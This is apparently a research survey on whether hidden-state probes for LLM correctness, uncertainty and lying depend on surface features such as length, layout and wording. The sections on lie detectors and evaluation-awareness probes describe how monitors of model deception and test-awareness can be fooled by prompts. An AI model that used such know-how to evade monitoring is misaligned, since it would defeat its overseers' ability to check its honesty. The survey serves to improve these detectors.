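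*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* offers indirect evidence that hidden states record the length of whole prompts. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, it fits a straight line that predicts the number from prompt length, then subtracts the prediction. This lowered the correctness probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. The subtraction would have changed almost nothing if the hidden states held no linear trace of length, so the probe had benefited from something that varies with length. Part of the loss may be real information about difficulty, though, because the subtraction also removes whatever difficulty shares with length.

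Hidden states can also be used to predict the answer's length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, using all layers together, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, the probes' average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. No predictor could have brought the error close to zero, because the model's answers to the same problem varied by 30 to 35 tokens across ten samples.

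A regression on the prompt's length and words predicted the answer's length with an error of about 50 tokens, so these visible features account for about half of the probe's advantage. Because hidden states can predict the answer's length, even a detector that reads them before the answer may be able to use that length as a cue.

Formatting is even easier to detect from hidden states. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) wrote the prompts for each of 31 tasks in ten formats. A classifier given 100 numbers summarising the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B identified the format with at least 98% accuracy on every task. The model's performance tended to vary more between formats on tasks where just two numbers were enough to tell the formats apart. Some differences in hidden states that look cosmetic may therefore accompany real differences in accuracy.

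Other researchers had used probes to detect whether a model distinguishes test questions from ordinary requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on benchmark questions and user prompts with matched lengths, and found that it had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. When another model rewrote the user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When the rewriting made the prompts formal and academic without imposing a layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

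The evidence on writing style is less clear. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) trained classifiers to tell users' own texts from a model's responses to the same inputs, and reports an AUROC above 0.85 at every layer. The classifiers could have done this partly by telling human writing from machine writing in general, without recognising anyone's personal style. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) finds that the individual neurons that separate literary styles lie mainly in late layers. Even in those layers, the average neuron separated the styles by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two results are compatible, since a probe can combine thousands of weak signals that would be hard to detect one at a time.

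Different features are easiest to read at different depths. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *LARFT* (2026) traced the forecast of answer length through the layers. Their results appear below with those of the other studies. The models have different numbers of layers, so the layer numbers are only roughly comparable.

| What the probe or neuron distinguished | Where the signal was readable | Study |
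|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens generated so far | Strongest in the second layer's attention output, weaker later, with a rise in the last layer | Moon and colleagues |
| Length of the coming answer, at the end of the prompt | Weak in early layers, strongest in the middle, weaker at the end | Dong and colleagues |
| Length of the coming answer, at its first token | From about layer 10 | *LARFT* |
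| Benchmark layout | Every layer tested, from 8 to 31 | Devbunova |
| A user's text or a model's | Every layer, increasingly with depth | *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* |
| Literary style, by single neurons | Late layers, with a peak at layer 18 | *Atomic Literary Styling* |

The model can count what is already in the text in its early layers, but it needs more processing to predict what will come. The table suggests that choosing a different layer for an uncertainty detector can change which surface features are prominent but is unlikely to avoid them all.

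### Paraphrases stay close, but a score can still move

Surface features do not dominate hidden states. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion with a paraphrase and with a similarly worded question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. The Watson question shared more wording with the original (an overlap score of 0.60, against 0.35 for the paraphrase), but the paraphrase's hidden state at the last token was more similar to the original's (0.98, against 0.93 for the Watson question).

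The example slightly overstates the pattern, since the Watson question changes the field as well as the person. But when Liu and colleagues paired each question in the dataset with the most similarly worded question on something else, the question's paraphrases were still clearly closer to it on average. Their method for updating a model's knowledge relies on this. It stores each update under the hidden state of a question and finds the right update for more than 93% of paraphrases.

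A probe needs a stronger guarantee. If two vectors of length r have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is

r √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2r

At a similarity of 0.93, the distance is 0.37r. If the vectors in this example are about equally long, the paraphrase moved the hidden state by a fifth of its length, more than half as far as switching to another person in another field did. Both similarities are high, probably because the hidden states of all such questions share a lot. A probe can use only the remaining differences.

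Suppose hidden states have length 10, w has length 1, and a question the model can answer gets a sum of 1, for a score of 0.73. If a paraphrase's hidden state has a similarity of 0.98 to the original's, the two are 2 units apart. If the hidden state moved in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the sum typically changes by about 2/64, or 0.03, and the score hardly changes. If it moved directly against w, the sum falls to −1 and the score to 0.27. The similarity is 0.98 in both cases because it measures how far the hidden state moved, not the direction, which the probe's score depends on.

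Liu and colleagues found a version of this problem in small modules they trained to alter a hidden state so that the model gives an updated answer. After 1,000 updates, the answers to the original questions had a similarity of 0.999 to the intended text, but the answers to paraphrases scored only 0.909. They raised the paraphrase score to 0.963 by adding random noise to the hidden states during training and penalising the modules when the noise changed the model's output. The paraphrases were just as close to the originals in both cases, so the improvement came from making the modules less sensitive to small changes in the hidden state.

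### Decodable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, a point that *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) takes from Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing. For example, *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models trained to recognise authors. One performs about four times as well as another, even though word length, capitalisation and punctuation are equally readable at the same layers in both. The difference in performance probably comes from how the models use these features.

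Decoding also doesn't always reveal what the probe has learned to detect. On mathematics problems, Merzouk and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", a probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. The experiment can't show whether the model was preparing to redo its work or the probe had simply learned to add tokens whenever it encountered "Wait".

Interventions provide better evidence that a model uses the length information in its hidden states. The line-break experiment is the strongest case because deleting the count damaged the one prediction that needs it. Merzouk and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along their probe's direction at layer 24, and average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. They note that the direction can control length but that this doesn't show the model ordinarily relies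 on it, and they did not test random directions for comparison. When Moon and colleagues amplified or reversed the units that best tracked length, the older Llama-2 models wrote shorter or longer summaries. The same intervention had little effect on models with a newer attention design unless the researchers fine-tuned them first, though the count was about as easy to read in those models.

An uncertainty detector may not use the same features of the hidden states as the model does. Devbunova's probe barely responded to a formal tone, but the hidden states may still have recorded it. Layout was easy to read at every layer, but a probe did not have to rely on it. When Devbunova trained a new probe on tests and ordinary requests in both layouts, it mistook only 7.2% of the reformatted user prompts for tests.

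## How a probe comes to depend on surface features

Hidden states can record a prompt's length or layout without harming an uncertainty detector. These features distort the detector's score only if four conditions all hold.

1. Hidden states encode the feature.
2. In the training data, the feature predicts whether the model's answer is right, through a real correlation or by chance in a small sample.
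3. Training gives the feature weight in the probe.
4. When people use the detector, the feature changes while correctness does not.

An edit that moves the hidden state by Δh then changes the probe's sum by w·Δh.

Each of the usual objections denies one premise. Reading a different layer, or removing length from the hidden states, is meant to keep the probe's input from encoding the feature. Training on more varied data is meant to stop the feature from predicting the label. Some people expect a probe to give length no weight if the hidden states contain a clear knowledge signal. Others point out that correctness changes along with length, which is true of the questions people naturally ask but need not be true of padded ones.

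### A probe with two inputs

Suppose a hidden state holds only two numbers, one for knowledge and one for brevity. Questions the model answers correctly average 1 on knowledge and 0.5 on brevity, and questions it gets wrong average −1 and −0.5. The two groups are the same size. Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

Linear discriminant analysis, which Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, gives the best linear weights for data like these:

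w = Σ⁻¹(μ_right − μ_wrong)

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average hidden states of the two groups. The matrix Σ holds the variance of each number in the hidden state within a group and the covariance between each pair of numbers. Σ has no effect in this example, so w = (1, 0.5) − (−1, −0.5) = (2, 1), and the bias is 0.

The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher sum than a random wrong one. The right answer's sum is higher by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 on average, and the difference has a variance of 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10. The AUROC is therefore Φ(5/√10) = 0.943, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that used only knowledge would reach Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, so using brevity as well improves the AUROC on the training data.

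A question the model knows, at (1, 0.5), has a sum of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. Padding that lowers brevity by 2 gives Δh = (0, −2) and w·Δh = −2. The sum falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.62, though the model knows the answer as well as before. Adding the same padding to every question leaves the AUROC at 0.943, but with a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags 41% of right answers, up from 13%.

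The AUROC changes only when the relation between brevity and correctness changes.

| Brevity in the new data | Probe with weights (2, 1) | Knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts correctness as in training | 0.943 | 0.921 |
| No longer predicts correctness | 0.897 | 0.921 |
| Predicts correctness in reverse | 0.829 | 0.921 |

When brevity stops predicting correctness, it only adds noise to the score. If the correlation reverses, so that longer questions are easier, brevity pushes the score the wrong way. The probe can do worse than knowledge alone even while brevity is still predictive. This happens once the gap in brevity between right and wrong answers shrinks to less than about 47% of its size in training.

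In a small training set, an irrelevant feature can separate right from wrong answers by chance as strongly as brevity does. With 25 right and 25 wrong answers, the average of an irrelevant number with a variance of 1 typically differs between the two groups by √(2/25), or 0.28. Among 4,096 independent numbers like this, one or two should differ by at least 1, which is the true gap for brevity in the example. The count would differ for real hidden states, because their numbers are not independent. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* used a training set of this size, with fifty labelled examples.

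But a weight on length is not always a shortcut. Suppose that brevity doesn't predict correctness but does affect the knowledge reading, so that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each group. The formula then gives weights of about (3.1, −1.9), and the negative weight removes brevity's effect on the knowledge reading. Padding that lowers brevity by 2 would also lower the knowledge reading by 1.2, and the two changes to the sum would cancel exactly. A probe can therefore have a weight on length without its output depending on length, so a test for dependence should check the whole of w·Δh rather than look for length among the weights.

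### When knowledge alone would be enough

Brevity improved the predictions in that example. But a probe can rely on a feature like brevity even when knowledge alone could classify every training example correctly, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

Their proof assumes an easy case for the probe, in which the intended feature and the correlated one occupy separate coordinates and the intended feature separates the two classes perfectly. Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. The probe still gives weight to the correlated feature if that feature indicates the correct class for the examples nearest the boundary.

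A probe can come to depend on brevity even when knowledge alone separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each answer is a point whose coordinates are knowledge and brevity, with two right answers at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two wrong ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only knowledge classifies all four correctly, but the nearest points are only 1 unit from its boundary. Weighting knowledge and brevity equally puts all four points √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Maximum-margin training therefore gives both features equal weight, although brevity is misleading for half of the examples. Padding the question at (1, 1) until its brevity is −1 then moves it exactly onto the boundary.

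Ordinary cross-entropy training approaches the same boundary if it runs for long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate. In large training sets, right and wrong answers usually overlap too much for a flat boundary to separate them. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,000 examples, whatever their labels, so this result is relevant to probes with small training sets.

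Kumar and colleagues aimed their proof at methods that use a probe to remove a concept from hidden states. They also proposed a way to measure dependence on a correlated feature, which they call the spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the correlation, and A* is the accuracy on those examples of a classifier that does not use the correlated feature. In the two-number example, the probe with weights (2, 1) correctly classifies 60% of right answers with a brevity of −1.5, and a probe that uses only knowledge correctly classifies 84% of them, so ψ is 0.29.

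Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the theory in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. One number always matched the label. Another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data in which the large number matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the large number and used the noise to memorise the training examples where that number did not match the label. Neither having more examples than weights nor the common practice of penalising large weights prevented this.

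Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that stop rewarding a classifier for pushing an example farther from the boundary once it is far enough away. In their linear setting, a classifier that puts every example at the same distance from the boundary must use only the reliable number. This works only if a feature completely determines the label. An uncertainty detector has only a noisy knowledge signal, so even ideal training would produce weights like (2, 1).

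### Correct answers and the training cutoff

A language model's training data end at a cutoff date. Researchers can conveniently collect questions that a model will get right or wrong by combining famous older facts with events after the cutoff. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that this makes "correct" and "before the cutoff" nearly the same label, so a probe trained to predict correctness may only detect that a question mentions 2025.

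Adding 153 obscure questions about facts from before the cutoff made a question's date less useful for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. For example, the model confidently names the wrong actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Without the obscure questions, predicting success for every question from before the cutoff and failure for every later one would be right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for always predicting failure. With them, this date rule is right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting failure.

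In a stricter version of the test, the probe was trained and scored only on questions from before the cutoff. Its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 52.7% for always choosing the more common label. This is not strong evidence of self-knowledge, because the study's four prompt-only predictors did almost as well. The first used the question's words and word pairs. The second used eight simple properties, including the question's length, the year it mentions and how many digits, commas and capitalised words it contains. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the expected difficulty.

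The eight simple properties alone gave 81.1% accuracy, and the best of the four predictors reached 81.8%. Visible features of the question could therefore account for nearly all of the probe's 32-point advantage. The comparison may slightly overstate how well these features predict, because many questions come from templates, and near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test data.

The result depends on the model. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best of the four predictors by 21 to 25 points on TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects. That model's probes kept 81% of their average advantage over guessing the more common label when the researcher moved them between datasets without retraining. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost all of this advantage, as one would expect if they had learned features specific to each dataset.

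### Lie detectors that respond to the prompt

The clearest evidence that scores follow the wrong feature comes from lie detectors, probes that estimate whether a model's statement contradicts what it would ordinarily say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as "a staunch flat-earther", which was assigned in the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation).

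Every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a role prompt, so a probe could predict the label from the system prompt alone. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers to each question after the same role prompt. They also built a test in which the answers that follow the instruction are the wrong ones. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

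| What the probe's training data contrasted | Different system prompts | Same role prompt | Obedience goes with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and dishonest answers after the same system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
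| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows learned from data in which the instructions revealed the label. Their scores fell below 0.5 once every answer had the same role prompt, meaning they tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones. The probes in the next two rows had no such clue in training, and their scores held steady. But they also failed when following the instructions meant giving a false answer, presumably because true answers in their training data were usually the expected ones.

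The researchers inserted answers that the model would not have given in that role, but this is unlikely to have disturbed the probes. In a control experiment, they placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, which also puts one of the two out of place, and the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.991.

A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is arguably not lying, so a probe that follows the role's beliefs may be measuring something reasonable. The arithmetic test avoids this problem because 7 + 6 is 13 in any role.

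von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row partly on prompts such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled "Yes" as the honest one. Adding these examples accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the row above. Other unwanted features probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of the researchers' tests for specific unwanted features, including the obedience test, yet only 0.171 when the role prompt was the same.

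### Probes trained without labels

Some researchers train probes without correctness labels because they hope to use them on questions too hard for people to grade. One method, contrast-consistent search, makes two copies of each prompt, one ending in a word such as "True" and the other in "False". It then looks for a direction in the hidden states along which the two copies get confident and opposite scores. The probe may find truth this way, but it may instead find any other feature that reverses when the last word changes.

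In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, along with the claim that the first was more correct. They then added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The professor's answer therefore supported the claim on some problems and contradicted it on others, so agreement with the professor meets the criterion of the unsupervised search as well as truth does.

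The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The comparison included several kinds of probe and methods that only prompt the model. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by no more than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The predictions of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

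The professor's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, so a probe trained with labels would have learned to use it only by chance. A probe trained without labels can come to depend mainly on a feature that doesn't predict correctness, so the second premise of the argument is unnecessary for these methods.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. But they infer salience from the failures, so they can't yet predict which features will cause trouble. Their results are fairly reassuring about style, since punctuation and tense did much less damage than a hint about the answer. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

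### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

Researchers commonly recommend training on several kinds of data. In the two-number example, suppose brevity predicts correctness in only half of the training data and is unrelated to it in the other half. The weight on brevity drops from 1 to about 0.47. The padding that lowered a known question's score from 0.92 to 0.62 now lowers it from 0.90 to 0.78, so the error is smaller but still present. If longer questions were harder in every dataset, adding more datasets would not reduce the error at all.

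Variety also helps with some concepts more than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. The data for each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Probes trained without the kind used for testing still achieved 95% of the full set's improvement in AUROC for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only about two-thirds for instruction following. The study did not test correctness, but the probes that Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two question sets scored close to chance on a third, which suggests that correctness may be one of the harder cases.

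The content of the extra data can matter more than the amount. One lie detector in the table above learned from true and dishonest answers given after the same system prompt, drawn from a dataset of 129,776 answers. It still scored lowest of the five when the obedient answers were the wrong ones. The orders to answer wrongly solved that problem by breaking the link between truth and obedience, but this approach only works if someone has already identified the link. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes another way to try to avoid unwanted correlations, which is to train probes on only some of the main directions in which hidden states vary.

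Bhandari and colleagues tried to break such links without collecting more varied data. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers to TriviaQA questions and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right answers were followed by each word equally often, and so were wrong answers, so the length or style of an answer could not predict the label by itself. They compared this probe with an ordinary one that read the end of the answer and directly predicted whether the answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC for Gemma-2-2b-it.

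| Test questions | Ordinary labels | "True" or "False" labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |

Across three models, probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets, while probes trained on ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. This fits the idea that the ordinary probes gain from shortcuts that work only on the dataset they were trained on.

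However, the new labels do not rule out shortcuts completely. Suppose 70% of short answers are right. "True" after a short answer is then accurate 70% of the time, and "False" only 30%. A probe that combines the answer's length with the added word can still beat chance without detecting correctness. A linear probe could do this only if the hidden state already contained the combination, but the probes in the table are small neural networks, which can compute it themselves. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the new labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

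## Testing whether a detector reads more than the visible text

A high AUROC does not show what information a probe uses. To check whether the probe depends on surface features, researchers compare it with a surface baseline, which uses only visible properties of the text such as length or word counts. They can also test the probe on examples that share a surface feature, or remove part of the input.

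A model's hidden states are a fixed function of the text it processes, so anyone with a copy of the model could compute them from the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, therefore count only the information that an observer of limited power, such as a linear classifier, can extract. By this definition, hidden states provide more than the visible text if a linear probe predicts correctness from them better than a simple predictor does from the text. The result depends on the text predictor the researcher picks, since a probe that outperforms word counts may still do worse than a stronger text predictor.

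### Answer length

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how well a detector can do using length alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets, with five worked examples in each prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The models also gave ten randomly sampled answers to each question. The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets.

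| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the sampled answers' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary across the sampled answers. Its correlation with answer length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and it performs about as well as the length measures. A detector that reads hidden states can therefore end up measuring mostly length. But none of the detectors compared is a trained probe, so the table can't show whether one would outperform the length measures. The spread of lengths is also more than a surface feature, because ten answers to one question that differ greatly in length probably differ in content too. Semantic entropy measures the same disagreement by comparing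 the answers' meanings.

Answer length can also affect the correctness labels. Many studies mark an answer right if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a threshold of 0.3, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below it, whether or not they were right. A detector that tracks length then gets credit for predicting the marking method's mistakes. On one dataset, with no worked examples in the prompt, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.873 with word-overlap labels but 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Duplicating sentences in the answers raised a measured AUROC on the same dataset from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition does not make an answer less accurate.

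### Comparing answers of similar length

A length-only predictor shows how well length alone separates right answers from wrong ones, but not how much of a probe's score comes from length. To find out, researchers can sort the answers into bands by length and compare only answers in the same band. AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers, so the banded version leaves out pairs from different bands. Within a narrow band, a detector that measured only length would score close to 0.5.

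*Grounding Probes* uses this control on RAGTruth, a set of responses that six language models wrote from supplied source texts. Human annotators marked the claims that the sources did not support. The probe reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it processes the source, the question and the finished response. With the largest observer, the probe's AUROC on 2,700 test responses was 0.894, compared with 0.664 for response length alone. Comparing only responses in the same tenth of the length distribution lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.881, so length accounts for little of its success.

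Results for separate tasks support this.

| Task | Response length alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.858 |
| Summarization | 0.515 | 0.838 |
| Turning structured records into prose | 0.482 | 0.880 |

The probe did best on the task where length was useless.

The type of task is a stronger surface cue than length. The share of responses containing unsupported claims ranged from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks and was 34.9% overall. With three tasks of equal size, these rates imply that a predictor given only the name of the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The probe's average AUROC across the separate tasks was 0.859. Comparing responses within tasks therefore lowered its AUROC by 0.035, while comparing them within length bands lowered it by 0.013. Each comparison controls only for the feature used to group the responses.

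Comparing inputs within length bands can also remove legitimate information, because length partly tracks difficulty. A large fall in the detector's performance is therefore ambiguous, but a small fall suggests that the detector gains little from length, whether as a superficial cue or as a sign of difficulty.

### Question length

A detector that reads the end of the prompt may depend on the question's length. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested this with 791,060 facts about Arab culture. For each fact, they wrote one question in Arabic and one in English, and had five models answer every question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right.

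For three of the models, the researchers trained linear probes on the last prompt token, using 5,000 examples for each model. Half were questions the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time, and half were questions it never answered correctly. Each half was split equally between the two languages. The probes' AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone scored at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60. These numbers come from an easy version of the task, since the examples leave out the questions in between.

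When Aijaz and colleagues matched the lengths of known and unknown questions for Gemma-4-31B, the probe still scored 0.831, well above chance. However, the drop of 0.059 is surprisingly large, given that question length is such a weak predictor. In *Grounding Probes*, response length was more predictive, yet controlling for it reduced performance much less. Matching may have left fewer training examples or changed the mix of subjects, but it is hard to tell with a matched result for only one model.

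A low score for question length is not evidence that answer length would also score low. A probe that reads the end of an answer can use both lengths, so it needs a control for each.

### Test sets that contain the answer

The choice of words can reveal more than length. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that wording explains much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison and eleven other models for parts of it.

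In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a right answer and a wrong one that the model didn't write, and the detector reads the hidden states while the model processes this text. In HaluEval, for example, the pairs came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT words its deliberate errors differently from its right answers, a probe can learn the difference in wording without detecting any uncertainty in Llama.

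To measure how much the wording gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compute a text score:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer. The calculation doesn't use a language model. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when the texts share no words.

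The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The other is DRIFT, the researchers' own linear probe, which reads the differences between four of the model's upper layers.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Text score | Azaria and Mitchell's method | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | In the prompt | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
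| MedHallu | In the prompt | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | In the prompt | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal questions | In the prompt | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | Generated freely | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Generated freely | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, comparing words did slightly better than DRIFT. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on the ready-made answers to 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. On HaluBench, where the answers are not in the prompt, the two probes reached about 0.91, and both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, the paper reports AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, which is about chance.

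### Is the text score a fair rival?

The text score has an advantage over any working detector because it uses the reference answer. Anyone with the reference could mark the model's answer directly, so the score is closer to a marking method than to a detector. A high value shows that right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart when the right one is available for comparison.

In the four datasets with ready-made answers, the prompt includes the reference, so the model's hidden states could contain the same comparison. But the results fit this explanation for only one of the two probes, and only on HaluEval. On the legal questions, the text score is 0.89 while both probes perform close to chance, so answers can differ plainly in wording without every probe detecting the difference.

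The formula is also incomplete. It gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC requires a score for every right answer and every wrong one. If each right answer were compared with itself, it would score 1, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on every dataset. The reported values are lower, so the calculation must have used another comparison that the formula does not specify.

A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the words of the same answers, with the same labels and no reference, to test whether wording alone distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on new questions. The experiment with freely generated answers is better evidence than the text score, but it changed the errors as well as the prompt. Llama's own mistakes may be harder to detect than errors ChatGPT wrote on request.

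The results for freely generated answers also call for caution. The text score on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. If 0.77 is right, wording is a fairly good predictor of whether an answer is right on HaluBench too, and the probes score about 0.14 higher. The best single methods also did as well on HaluBench with 20 training examples as with the full set. This suggests that right and wrong answers differ in a large and simple way, possibly in style.

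On RAGTruth, the main results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78, outside the stated range of 0.43 to 0.57. The claim that detectors fail on this dataset also conflicts with *Grounding Probes*, in which probes on four observers scored between 0.879 and 0.894. The most likely reason for the conflict is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had at most 400 training responses, and DRIFT has 49,164 inputs per response. The probes in *Grounding Probes* had 15,090 training responses and 512 inputs. The near-chance scores probably reflect the difficulty of learning from a few hundred examples, so they are weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

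### Ten visible features

Villuri and colleagues built a text baseline that avoids the problem with the reference answer. They had language models write conclusions to logic problems, and two stronger models graded them. They trained a classifier on ten visible features of each conclusion, covering its length, format and completeness, and compared it with a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the conclusion.

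| Marking of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The visible features worked better because the models' failures were often fragments or half of a conclusion, which anyone can see without knowing any logic. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve the classifier.

These features are unavailable before the model answers, so the researchers used four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt. These measures beat every probe on new kinds of problem. Similarly, for facts from before a model's training cutoff, simple properties of the question nearly matched a probe.

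The marking method also affected these results. The researchers first marked answers by checking for keywords from the expected conclusion, and on those labels the visible features scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Whether an answer contains the keywords depends partly on its form, so any hidden state that contains information about the form will predict the label. Testing on new data does not reveal this problem if the new answers are marked the same way. When the judges marked the answers strictly, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

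These results come from small models that often fail to finish a sentence. A stronger model's errors are usually complete and fluent, so the same ten features would probably predict them less well.

### Removing part of the input

Whether an answer is right often depends on something outside it, such as a question or a source document. If a probe scores almost as well when that text is missing from the input, most of its success can't come from checking the answer against that text.

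Villuri and colleagues used this control in a second experiment, designed so that the model's visible answer would carry no information about the correct one. Qwen3-0.6B received a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single edit that made them invalid, such as an added "not". The model replied YES every time, but a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion scored 0.76, and a classifier on the output of a separate text encoder scored 0.64.

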